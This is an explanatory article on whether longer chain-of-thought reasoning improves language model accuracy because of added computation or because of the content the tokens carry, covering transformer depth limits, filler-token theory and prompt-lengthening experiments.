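# How the length of a language model's reasoning affects its accuracy, and whether added computation explains it

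## What reasoning length is, and two accounts of why it might help

A language model can answer a question immediately or write other text first. The text before the final answer is its chain of thought, and the number of tokens in it is the reasoning length. (A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark.) Models often get more questions right when they write a chain of thought, especially on problems that take several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples with written-out reasoning before each question. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models they tried. On problems that need only one step, accuracy rose very little and sometimes fell.

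Researchers disagree about why the extra text helps. The model may need what the text contains, such as a running total or a fact it recalled two sentences earlier. Or the wording may hardly matter, and any text may help because producing it adds processing before the answer. These explanations have different implications for whether to let a model reason for longer. Telling them apart requires knowing something about what a model does between tokens.

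### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The original design had stacks of six layers. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and is one of the models that *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) examines.

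At every position in the text, each layer first uses attention to bring in information from other positions. It works out how relevant each one is, then adds up the information they hold, weighted by relevance. A small network then processes the result at each position separately. While a model is generating text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

At the top of the stack, the model turns the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, and picks one. This whole run, from the input up through all the layers to one new token, is a forward pass. The model then appends the new token to the text and runs again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

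S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where S(k) is the text after k rounds, M(S(k)) is the single token that a forward pass yields from it, and ⊕ means "append".

They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person has to write anything worth keeping on the board.

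The comparison is good but slightly too strict. A model stores the numbers it computed at earlier positions in a key-value cache, and later positions draw on them through attention. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the text. Still, a position can hold useful intermediate work even when the token printed there is uninformative, and much of the later argument depends on that possibility.

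Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, except when the model writes a token, which enters the next forward pass at the bottom. What layer 9 computes at one position can reach layer 10 at a later position, but what layer 90 computes can reach layer 1 only through a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a transformer's working memory.

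*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains what this means for serial depth, the longest run of computations in which each depends on the result of the one before. A longer input adds more positions to process in parallel, but the depth of a forward pass stays at the number of layers. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input, so a chain of T tokens requires T forward passes in sequence.

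### What counts as reasoning, and how to measure its absence

Wei and colleagues used "chain of thought" to mean a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language. The term is now used more loosely, and here it means everything the model writes before the final answer, whether or not a reader would accept it as reasoning. Worked examples in the prompt can elicit a chain of thought, as can the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone.

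Developers can also train a language model to write a long chain of thought before answering, and a model trained this way is called a reasoning model. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model for a correct final answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this training shapes the chain only indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The training therefore does not directly reward a chain for being tidy, or even readable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits much recent progress to models that process information for longer and write out their steps, but notes that their chains can be irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive. Token count alone therefore does not show whether a long chain contains a lot of reasoning or a lot of padding.

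Not every study counts tokens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided chains into sentences, and theirs averaged four.

The natural baseline is a reasoning length of zero, and no-reasoning accuracy is the model's accuracy when it must answer immediately. A model asked for only the answer may reason anyway, so *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) separates asking the model to answer immediately from forcing it to. In the forced condition, the experimenters write the opening of the answer box, and the model can add at most 16 tokens.

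### One problem answered three ways

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The task is to work out how many apples it has now.

If the model has to answer immediately, it must do the whole calculation in one forward pass. One layer has to compute the difference, 3, and a later layer has to add 6 to it (or the layers have to do the same sum in another order). In the illustration, the model immediately answers 27, which is wrong.

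Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, are the same for every question, so they carry no information about this one. But the model's layers still run at each dot. Through attention, a dot's position can gather the 23 and the 20 from the question and hold their difference in the numbers computed there, and the answer position can then use that difference. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studies this arrangement. Only experiments can show whether a given model uses this extra capacity. The model cannot use the dots to send a result back to the bottom layer, because the next token is a dot whatever the layers have computed.

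With written steps, the model produces 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. These tokens add positions, just as the dots do, but the written 3 is also an intermediate result. Every later forward pass has it in the input, available from the lowest layer up, and needs only to add 6. Writing steps also exposes the model to mistakes. If it had written 5 instead of 3, the later passes would have used the 5, and the answer would likely have been 11.

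For a problem this small, it should hardly matter whether the model writes dots or steps, because two easy sums fit into dozens of layers. Current models can do much more than that without a chain of thought. Baherwani and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B, after seeing ten example questions with only their answers, multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time this way. A model needs to write down intermediate results when a problem has more steps that must be done in order than the model has layers to do them in.

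### The two accounts

On the pure added-computation account, reasoning tokens improve answers only by giving the model more processing, whatever the tokens are. On the content account, they improve answers through the information they carry to later steps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction between a "forward-pass-computation hypothesis" and a "semantic-trace hypothesis".

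Both sides can agree that every extra token adds computation, and that information is useless until a later pass computes something with it. They disagree about whether a model would lose accuracy if an experimenter replaced the tokens of a chain with the same number of different ones.

The content account does not require the information to be readable by people. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems. The program could write out 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 as it goes. It would work just as well if it wrote 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtracted ten from each number whenever it read one. The second list would look like nonsense to a reader, but every later step depends on it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) makes the related claim that, in language models, the existence of the intermediate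 values matters more than their form. So a chain that looks meaningless is not by itself evidence for the added-computation account. A fair test needs tokens that don't depend on the question, such as the same tokens for every question.

The added-computation account comes in two versions, and the literature does not always keep them apart. In the strict version only the number of tokens matters. Write A(q, c) for a given model's chance of answering question q correctly after chain c, and |c| for the length of the chain. The strict version then amounts to

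A(q, c) = f(q, |c|),

which means that any two chains of equal length do equally well on the same question. Hardly anyone defends this outright. Wei and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues raised the idea that computation alone explains the benefit in order to test it, and neither group found a benefit from dots.

In the more modest workspace version, extra positions give the model room to compute, provided their tokens do not disrupt it. Pfau and colleagues built a number-matching task that shows how this room could be useful. Each dot can add up one pair of inputs while neighbouring dots handle other pairs, and the answer position then attends to all the dots. The equation above still holds in this version, but only for chains that leave the model's normal working intact.

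Real cases support that proviso. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly on some tasks when they inserted dots, and suggested that such sequences were unlike anything in the model's training. Baherwani and colleagues found that using lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. This collapse counts against the strict version, because a filler of about the same length, made of Fibonacci numbers, slightly raised the same model's accuracy. Length can apparently reduce accuracy too. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the benefit of filler grows with the amount of filler, levels off, and declines when the filler gets very long. A drop that only accompanies added length does not count against the strict version, which leaves open whether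 accuracy rises or falls as tokens accumulate. All three findings are compatible with the workspace version.

The workspace version may be too hard to refute, because no result could count against it if every failure is attributed to disruption after the fact. Disruption is a fair explanation when there is separate evidence of it, such as a broken answer format, but a suspect one when the only evidence is the lower score. A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model used the extra tokens for useful computation, because inserting tokens also changes positions and attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues therefore don't credit the gains to extra computation alone. Recent models do gain from filler, though. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on competition maths problems it had to answer immediately.

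Serial depth does not fit neatly into either version. The added-computation idea is often described as more serial steps before the answer, as Wang and Reid do. But the extra depth comes from tokens that carry results back to the model's first layer, and such tokens are content. An account on which content is irrelevant can therefore appeal to the additional width but not the additional depth.

### What each account predicts

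Many discussions also assume, without saying so, that more computation never hurts, which in the notation above means that f(q, |c|) never falls as |c| grows. Neither version of the added-computation account implies this, because both only explain where the benefit of reasoning comes from when there is one. Someone could hold that tokens matter only through processing and also believe that, past some point, more processing makes a model abandon right answers. The predictions below do not depend on this assumption.

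| Case | Strict version: only the number of tokens matters | Workspace version: extra positions give room to compute | Content account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier reasoning, same content | Same effect as any other tokens of that number | Gain where the model can use more room, if the wording does not disrupt it | Little or no change |
| Meaningless tokens | As good as real reasoning of equal length | As good as real reasoning of equal length, unless the tokens disrupt the model | No gain from the tokens' information, since they carry none |
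| Equal length, altered content | No change | No change, unless the alteration disrupts the model | Accuracy falls if later steps needed what the alteration removed or corrupted |
| Very long reasoning | Rise or fall, but identical for all chains of that length | Gain levels off; a fall needs disruption or harmful extra processing | Depends on the added text: useful steps help, errors and distractions hurt |

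The middle two rows best distinguish the accounts, because they hold length fixed or remove the information, and the accounts make conflicting predictions in those cases. The last row distinguishes them least, even though falling accuracy at great length has attracted the most attention. A fall is compatible with every column unless the extra assumption is made, in which case it would refute the strict version.

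The columns don't cover every possibility. A model might benefit somewhat from room and more from information, and Wang and Reid conclude that neither account alone fully explains their results.

Published results conflict on whether longer reasoning improves accuracy. According to Wang and Reid's summary, Jin and colleagues lengthened the reasoning steps in a prompt's worked examples in 2024 and saw better answers across eight benchmarks, although some of the additions did little more than tell the model to reread the question. Even incorrect reasoning could help if it was long enough. Ghosal and colleagues found in 2025 that additional thinking helps at first but eventually lowers accuracy, and other researchers have since built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning length increases, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The older result doesn't establish that added computation helps,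 and the newer ones don't rule it out. A reminder to reread the question may help for reasons unrelated to its length, and a model tends to write its longest chains on the attempts it finds hardest, where it would often have been wrong anyway.

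## What theory says extra tokens can and cannot compute

Mathematics can settle part of this disagreement, because a transformer's layers limit how many operations it can do one after another. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and 100 dots are placed between the question and the answer. Information from the question can reach the answer by many routes. For example, it might pass through three layers at its original position, move to the 40th dot, pass through ten more layers there, and then move to the 90th dot. But information can only move to higher layers on the way, so every route passes through at most 60 layers, no matter how many dots are added.

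If the model writes the 100 tokens itself, each one starts a new pass through the layers. Writing them and then the answer takes 101 passes, or about 6,000 layers in sequence. However, the link between one pass and the next is narrow, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits.

Filler tokens such as dots let a model do more computation in parallel, with little added time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a computer can process all the filler at once because it has the tokens in advance, whereas it must generate a written chain of reasoning one token at a time.

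### Problems that need room but little depth

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that wide but shallow circuits can solve. These circuits consist of simple gates arranged in layers. Some gates output 1 if all their inputs are 1, some if any input is 1, and others, called threshold gates, if at least a set number of inputs are 1. The number of layers must stay the same however long the input gets, and the number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in the input's length n (as n² or n³, say, but not as 2ⁿ). A single threshold gate can tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s. TC0 also contains problems that look harder, such as finding any given digit of the product of two long numbers.

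Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with realistic numerical precision cannot solve anything outside TC0 if it answers immediately. Pfau and colleagues explain why filler does not change this. If a question has n tokens and the filler has n², the whole text is still only polynomially long, and the equivalent circuit is wider but no deeper. Whether padding let a transformer solve everything in TC0 or only some of it remained open until 2025, when Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens recognize exactly the problems in TC0.

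Their proof expresses a problem as a logical formula whose variables range over positions in the input, and gives each combination of values its own padding token. Suppose the question is whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero. Three variables with 20 possible values each make 8,000 combinations, so the model gets 8,000 padding tokens. At each token, the model looks up the three corresponding numbers and checks their sum, and later layers use attention to count the successes. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, and a longer list needs more padding but no more layers.

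Results about idealized transformers may not hold for real ones. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, which real attention only approximates. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that the conclusion also holds for ordinary attention, for wider and narrower models, and under different rules for how a model may change with the length of its input. The conclusion does depend on numerical precision. If the numbers inside the model keep the same number of bits however long the text gets, padded transformers drop to a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have no threshold gates and cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Reaching TC0 takes precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, from about 10 bits for a thousand tokens to 20 for a million.

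A transformer can solve problems outside TC0 if its written chain of thought is long enough, according to 2023 theorems by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Feng and colleagues, which Pfau and colleagues cite. This advantage depends on standard conjectures in complexity theory that TC0 is smaller than certain classes that contain it.

### Tracking a ball under five cups

Working out the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements is a problem thought to lie outside TC0. The cup game is a familiar version. Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in place 1. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 4, then 4 and 2, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 3. The ball moves from place 1 to 4, then to 2, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 3.

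A model that writes down the ball's place after every swap does very little computation in each forward pass. It reads the last place it wrote, finds the next swap and checks whether that swap moves the ball. This takes the same few layers whether the game has four swaps or ten thousand, so only the chain has to get longer as the game does.

Without writing anything, the model has to follow the whole game inside its layers. If it handles one swap per layer, 60 layers get it through 60 swaps. A cleverer method is to merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement of the five cups, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps shrink to one rearrangement in ten rounds. The model now needs far fewer layers, but the number still rises with the length of the game, and on the standard conjectures no fixed number is enough for every length. Dots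 are no help here. They supply more places to work, and what the model runs short of is rounds. (The number of cups matters. With three or four, the possible rearrangements have a simpler structure and the problem falls inside TC0.)

A written chain lets a model do more serial computation only if its tokens depend on intermediate results. If the experimenter fixes the tokens beforehand, the layers can process the whole text in a single pass, and the depth is back to 60. Repeating the question before the answer has the same limit, because the repeated text varies with the question but not with anything the model has worked out. Pfau and colleagues call it "instance-adaptive computation" when the work at a later token depends on a result found at an earlier one, and they note that filler cannot support it.

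On a long enough game, an idealized transformer can answer correctly after a list of ball positions but not after a row of dots with the same number of tokens. At least for tasks like this one, that is a problem for the pure added-computation account and favours the content account, whether or not a person could read the list.

### From idealized transformers to trained ones

The theorems show what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but not whether training would find those weights. Pfau and colleagues got small transformers to use dots only with specially designed training data. The amount of padding can also be impractically large. A formula with three variables needs a billion padding tokens when the question is a thousand tokens long.

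The limits are also looser than they look. A 60-layer model could handle a thousand swaps by merging them in pairs, even if each round of merging took six layers. If a real model loses track of the ball after 30 swaps when it has to answer immediately, it either hasn't learned this method or makes mistakes in carrying it out, and TC0 is not the reason. The theorems also concern getting every case right at every length, whereas experiments measure the share of questions a model gets right at the lengths tested, so a model can fail the theorems' standard and still score 95%.

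Some models can gain serial depth without writing text. A looped transformer sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that looping adds depth and padding adds width, and that the two together go beyond TC0 under the usual conjectures, though not as far as a written chain. In *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) review this work and warn against crediting depth too quickly. In one construction they discuss, a looped model reproduces m steps of a written chain in m loops, but it also has m extra token positions, a wider internal representation and more attention heads. Looped models still have to store intermediate results, which they carry forward in their internal numbers instead of in text.

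These results cannot explain why longer reasoning would lower accuracy. Extra tokens never reduce what an idealized transformer can compute, because it could ignore any it didn't need. To explain a decline in accuracy, a theory has to allow for the model making mistakes.

### Mistakes that add up

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, built such a theory around long additions. They measure a chain's length in steps rather than tokens. The sum 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 contains six additions, which a model can do in six steps of one addition each or two steps of three. After each step, the model writes out what is left to add.

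There are two ways for a step to go wrong. The model can misstate the next sub-problem, or state it correctly and get the answer wrong. Let T be the number of additions in the whole task, N the number of steps, M the model's ability and C the hardest task that its training prepared it for. In their simplest version, Wu and colleagues put the chance of misstating a sub-problem at T/C, whatever the size of the step. The chance of miscalculating is T/(NM), which is the number of additions per step divided by the model's ability. If the final answer is right only when every step is right, accuracy is

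A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N,

where α is a constant that does not depend on the number of steps.

Splitting the task into more steps makes each calculation easier, so the probability of calculating every step correctly, (1 − T/(NM))^N, rises with the number of steps N, ever more slowly, towards e^(−T/M). But the risk of misstating a sub-problem doesn't shrink with the size of the step, so the probability of stating every sub-problem correctly, (1 − T/C)^N, falls by the same proportion with each added step. When N is small, the gain from easier calculations outweighs this loss, and accuracy rises. Once the calculations are easy, splitting them further gains little, and accuracy falls.

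With α = 1 and C = 1,000, the formula gives these values:

| Additions in the task (T) | Model's ability (M) | Accuracy in one step | Best number of steps | Accuracy at the best number | Accuracy at one addition per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 4 | 56% | 54% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 6 | 30% | 24% |
| 10 | 40 | 74% | 2 | 75% | 70% |

The peak moves towards more steps for harder tasks and towards fewer for more able models. When T is small compared with C, the peak is at roughly √(TC/2)/M steps, so doubling the model's ability halves the best number of steps, and doubling the task's difficulty raises it by about 41%. The best step size also grows with difficulty, from 2.5 additions per step in the first row to 3.3 in the second.

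Wu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small GPT-2 models on additions, with a marker in the prompt to set the step size. All three predictions held. Models did best on harder sums with more steps and larger ones, and models with more layers did best with fewer steps. On sums with 24 additions, one model did best with five steps, getting 96% right. When they trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers, it shifted towards the five-step chains. If the same happens in large models, training will have removed some of the excess length that harms accuracy before anyone measures it.

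The theory's weak point is its assumption of a constant risk of misstating a sub-problem, since the decline depends on it. That risk is plausible in this task, where the model has to copy out the rest of the sum at every step, but a model that tracks a ball writes one number per swap and has much less to copy. The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a task instead of modeling them separately. That seems hard to justify for reasoning models, which often go back and correct themselves, because a long chain with many corrections could still be reliable.

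Other researchers have found the same shift in the peak and explained it differently. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning settles on longer reasoning for harder maths problems, and on shorter reasoning for stronger models within the Llama and Qwen families. It attributes this to a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length in another way and criticises Wu and colleagues for relying on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty, although Wu and colleagues also show that the peak survives under more general assumptions. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same shape from answers becoming more variable as reasoning continues. Because several explanations predict the same curve, finding a peak in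 real data does little to identify its cause.

### Attention spread over a longer chain

In the formula above, the fiftieth step of a chain is no riskier than the first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, think it is riskier. To take the next step, a model has to find the current state of the problem in a growing text of its own, and its attention spreads over more and more positions as it does so. They write the chance of an error at step d as

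ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is a base rate and γ/L sets how fast the rate climbs. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most exp(−mε₀ − γm(m+1)/(2L)). For GPT-4o they use a base rate of 0.02 and a climb of 0.001 per step, so the risk doubles from 2% to 4% by step 20. The chance of a flawless chain falls below half after about 22 steps. The base rate alone would have left it at 64%, so even on this theory the climbing risk does less of the damage than the ordinary risk of each step.

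The main evidence comes from puzzles much like the cup game. A model sees 8, 12 or 16 items in one order and must find a series of swaps between neighbours that puts them in another order. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that need ten swaps and 34% of those that need thirty. However, this compares easy puzzles with hard ones, rather than short and long chains on the same puzzle. Any theory in which steps can fail predicts a drop in accuracy, but accuracy fell faster than it would if the risk of error were the same at every step. This is consistent with a risk that rises as the chain gets longer, though it would also happen if the right swap were harder to find in puzzles that need more swaps.

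Guo and colleagues tried to distinguish their explanation from the possibility that models reason at the wrong length. If length were the problem, they argued, further training on chains of the best length should recover at least 5 percentage points of accuracy, and a prompt that encourages longer reasoning should add more than 10. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 such chains raised its accuracy by 0.9 points, and the prompt added 0.6 to 1.2 points across twelve models.

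These small gains are only weak evidence against Wu and colleagues. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are their own extrapolations, and the error-accumulation formula doesn't imply them. In the second row of the table, choosing the best number of steps instead of the longest chain raises accuracy only from 24% to 30%, because the task is mostly beyond the model at any length. Another of Guo and colleagues' results favors Wu and colleagues. Telling the models how many swaps the puzzle needed raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points, and the average of 5.7 clears the 5-point threshold. The safest reading is that choosing a better length isn't enough for models to do well on very deep puzzles, which is compatible with both theories. Guo and colleagues think that both mechanisms probably contribute.

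The direct evidence about attention is limited. In five open models, attention was more spread out where accuracy was lower, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74, but both quantities change with depth and might do so independently. Guo and colleagues estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for about 11% of the growth in error that their formula requires. They attribute the rest to weakening attention on the tokens that matter most, which they did not measure separately.

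The plain cup game would make a better test because all the swaps are about equally hard. A researcher could take only the chains that are still correct at step 10, 50 or 200 and count how often the next step goes wrong. A flat error rate would support Wu and colleagues' simple error-accumulation formula, and a rising one would support the attention explanation. Guo and colleagues inferred their error rates from overall accuracy instead of counting errors this way. Adding meaningless text between the steps could also help distinguish the two explanations. If the amount of text weakens attention, enough filler should lower accuracy, whereas in the error-accumulation formula only steps that can go wrong lower it.

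## Experiments that lengthen the worked examples in a prompt

A simple way to study reasoning length is to give a model longer worked examples and see whether it answers better. Early chain-of-thought prompts usually contained such examples, like the eight that Wei and colleagues put before each question. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) chose the eight problems from a dataset's training set whose solutions had the most steps, counting each line as a step.

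On GSM8K these solutions averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 in the hand-written examples, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.4%. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, improved from 29.3% to 47.3% on MathQA, another maths dataset. Most of the MathQA gain had little to do with length, though, because Codex already reached 40.5% with eight randomly chosen MathQA problems as its examples.

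Fu and colleagues also tested whether the amount of text in the prompt could explain the gains. Eight nine-step examples and 24 three-step examples both contain 72 steps, but accuracy on GSM8K was 58.5% with the first set and 51% with the second. Choosing the examples with the most characters made the prompt 50% longer but did not improve accuracy. These examples gave 57% on GSM8K and 31% on MathQA, compared with 42.5% on MathQA for the examples with the most steps. So the number of steps in each example mattered more than the length of the prompt. Models that saw long solutions also wrote more steps of their own.

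But problems with nine-step solutions are usually harder, and these examples may have taught the models more. A cleaner experiment would keep the same problems and lengthen their solutions.

### Longer solutions to the same problems

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, ran that experiment, mostly on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They used eight datasets. GSM8K, MultiArith, SingleEq, SVAMP and AQuA contain maths problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need common sense. In Letter, the model has to join the last letters of several words. In Coin, it has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not.

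The experiments started from two sets of worked examples. People wrote the solutions in one set by hand, and the other came from Auto-CoT, a method that picks a varied selection of questions and has the model write the solutions. GPT-4 then rewrote the solutions to include five kinds of extra steps: explaining important words, repeating the question, restating the progress so far, checking the answer and setting up an equation. The aim was to add steps without adding new information about the problem.

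In one expanded example, Mark has $85 and buys ten books at $5 each, and the question is how much he has left. Two short calculations would be enough. The expanded solution first restates the question ("How much money does Mark have left?") and then repeats it as the thing to calculate. It continues with the line "Start looking for information about money now" and lists the $85, the ten books and their price. It then calculates that Mark spent $50 and that "money = +85 - 50 = 35", so he has $35 left. GPT-3.5 copied this pattern when the next question was how many bags of fruit Charlie had picked. It repeated the question and wrote that it was looking for information about bags.

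Jin and colleagues also tried a prompt without examples, adding "you must think more steps" to the usual "Let's think step by step". The table shows GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy in percent before and after each change, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Adding "you must think more steps" | Expanding hand-written examples | Expanding Auto-CoT examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.1 → 76.1 | 64.7 → 70.1 | 65.8 → 78.8 |
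| MultiArith | 91.5 → 95.2 | 93.5 → 97.0 | 94.0 → 97.2 |
| AQuA | 55.6 → 62.1 | 55.0 → 62.5 | 65.0 → 64.0 |
| SingleEq | 87.4 → 87.4 | 92.1 → 89.0 | 92.0 → 92.7 |
| SVAMP | 80.0 → 80.0 | 82.3 → 85.2 | 81.9 → 83.7 |
| StrategyQA | 58.3 → 72.6 | 65.3 → 68.9 | 65.3 → 70.3 |
| Letter | 69.0 → 69.0 | 75.0 → 77.8 | 73.5 → 71.2 |
| Coin | 93.0 → 97.0 | 92.7 → 97.3 | 93.0 → 99.0 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and in three of them by 12 to 14 points. The added instruction changed nothing on SingleEq, SVAMP or Letter. (The averages before and after are identical to the last printed digit, which is odd, since the SVAMP runs without the instruction varied by about 1.4 points.)

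Expansion lowered accuracy in three cases. The largest drop was from 92.1% to 88.97%, on SingleEq with hand-written examples. These drops matter more than their size suggests, because Jin and colleagues report each dataset at the number of steps that worked best. It seems that no expanded version of the hand-written examples matched the original on SingleEq. Choosing the best number of steps afterwards also makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new questions.

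Jin and colleagues describe the relationship between added steps and accuracy as roughly linear for up to six added steps. They also conclude that hard tasks need more steps than easy ones, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' error-accumulation theory. Jin and colleagues' comparison of three models on GSM8K fits the theory less well. GPT-4, the strongest, tolerated added steps best and showed no fall in accuracy, whereas in the theory stronger models do best with fewer steps.

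### Compressed examples and wrong ones

Jin and colleagues also tested the reverse by shortening the examples. They picked two neighbouring sentences at random and had GPT-4 merge them as concisely as possible without losing information. Accuracy fell to about the level the model reached with no examples.

Jin and colleagues then put one wrong step into each expanded example. This made very little difference in arithmetic but reduced accuracy more in Coin, where they suggest one error often disrupts the whole chain. They also changed the numbers in the examples so that the questions and solutions no longer matched. With expanded Auto-CoT examples, this cut GSM8K accuracy from 78.8% to 75.2%, still well above the 65.8% for the original examples. They concluded that the length of a chain matters more than whether it is correct.

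### Whether the gains come from added computation

The finding that longer reasoning helps even when part of it is wrong seems to support the view that added computation alone explains the benefit, but this inference has several weak points. Jin and colleagues don't make the argument, and they state that they did not analyse in depth why more steps help, though others have cited their study as support for that view.

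Worked examples come before the question in a prompt, and the model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so its computation on the tokens added to the examples can't use the question. The longer examples can show the model how to solve problems of this kind, but for added computation to explain the gains, they must also have led the model to write a longer chain of reasoning itself. They probably did, since GPT-3.5 imitated their patterns. But Jin and colleagues measured length by the steps they added to the examples, and they counted each of the five kinds of addition as one step, however many words it took, so a prompt with more "steps" demonstrates more techniques.

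The techniques also add content. In Coin, restating which side is up after every person's turn records the current state, just as writing down the ball's place does in the cup game. An equation stores a result that the model would otherwise have to work out again, and a check can catch a mistake. Although a reader could derive all of this from the question, the content account is about information that later steps use, and 85 − 50 = 35 is useful to the next step. Repeating the question comes closest to adding length without content, but the table does not separate its effect from that of the other four techniques.

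The errors in the wrong-step test are milder than its name suggests. In one of the arithmetic examples, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the faulty line is "10 + 8 = 48". The total is right, and the next sentence gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. A model that imitates this example will still add the two numbers. One of the examples meant to be correct may also contain an error. It is about taking a taxi from Tokyo to a museum in New York, and the paper's appendix gives the answer as "yes", though this could be a misprint.

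*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) had already tested examples with entirely invalid reasoning. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, still got 39.5% on GSM8K, compared with 48.5% for valid reasoning and 15.4% for examples with only answers. But the model did not copy the invalid reasoning. When its answer was right, its own steps were nearly always valid, so the examples seem to have shown it what sort of text to write, while it supplied the content itself. This weakens the result's apparent support for the idea that length is what matters. Relevance mattered much more than validity. When the reasoning in the examples had nothing to do with their questions, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning, even though the model still had step-by-step text to imitate.

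A more direct test is to lengthen the examples with irrelevant material. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, inserted true but irrelevant sentences into worked solutions. One solution to an addition problem in base 9, for example, lists the Earth's five oceans partway through. With the original eight-step solutions, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was 46.4%. It fell to 39.3% with two irrelevant sentences per example, 30.3% with four, and 26.6% with six. This may not count against the workspace version, because the irrelevant sentences plausibly disrupt the model. But the result does rule out the claim that longer examples help whatever they contain.

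Zhou and colleagues also inserted false calculations, and accuracy dropped to 23.2%, 10.1% and finally 6.0%, below the model's 7.2% without examples. This contrasts with the finding that errors in arithmetic examples hardly matter. GPT-3.5 could already do ordinary sums, so one wrong line probably did not mislead it, but it likely needed the examples to learn how to add in base 9. The base-9 examples also contained several errors instead of one.

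Experiments that train a model on worked solutions, instead of putting them in the prompt, had similar results. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 4,618 long chains from a reasoning model, which raised its average on four maths benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. Replacing 70% of the digits in the chains with random ones lowered the trained model's average by only about four points. Deleting two thirds of the steps lowered it to 53.5%, which was worse than before training, even though the model's outputs became nine times as long and were full of phrases typical of reasoning models.

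### What can be said for the study

The compression test is stronger evidence than the other tests. Shortening the worked examples without removing information lowered accuracy substantially, which should not happen if only information mattered. Together with the gains from expanding the examples and from using an instruction without examples, this result makes a reasonable case that the number of steps matters even when the facts stay the same.

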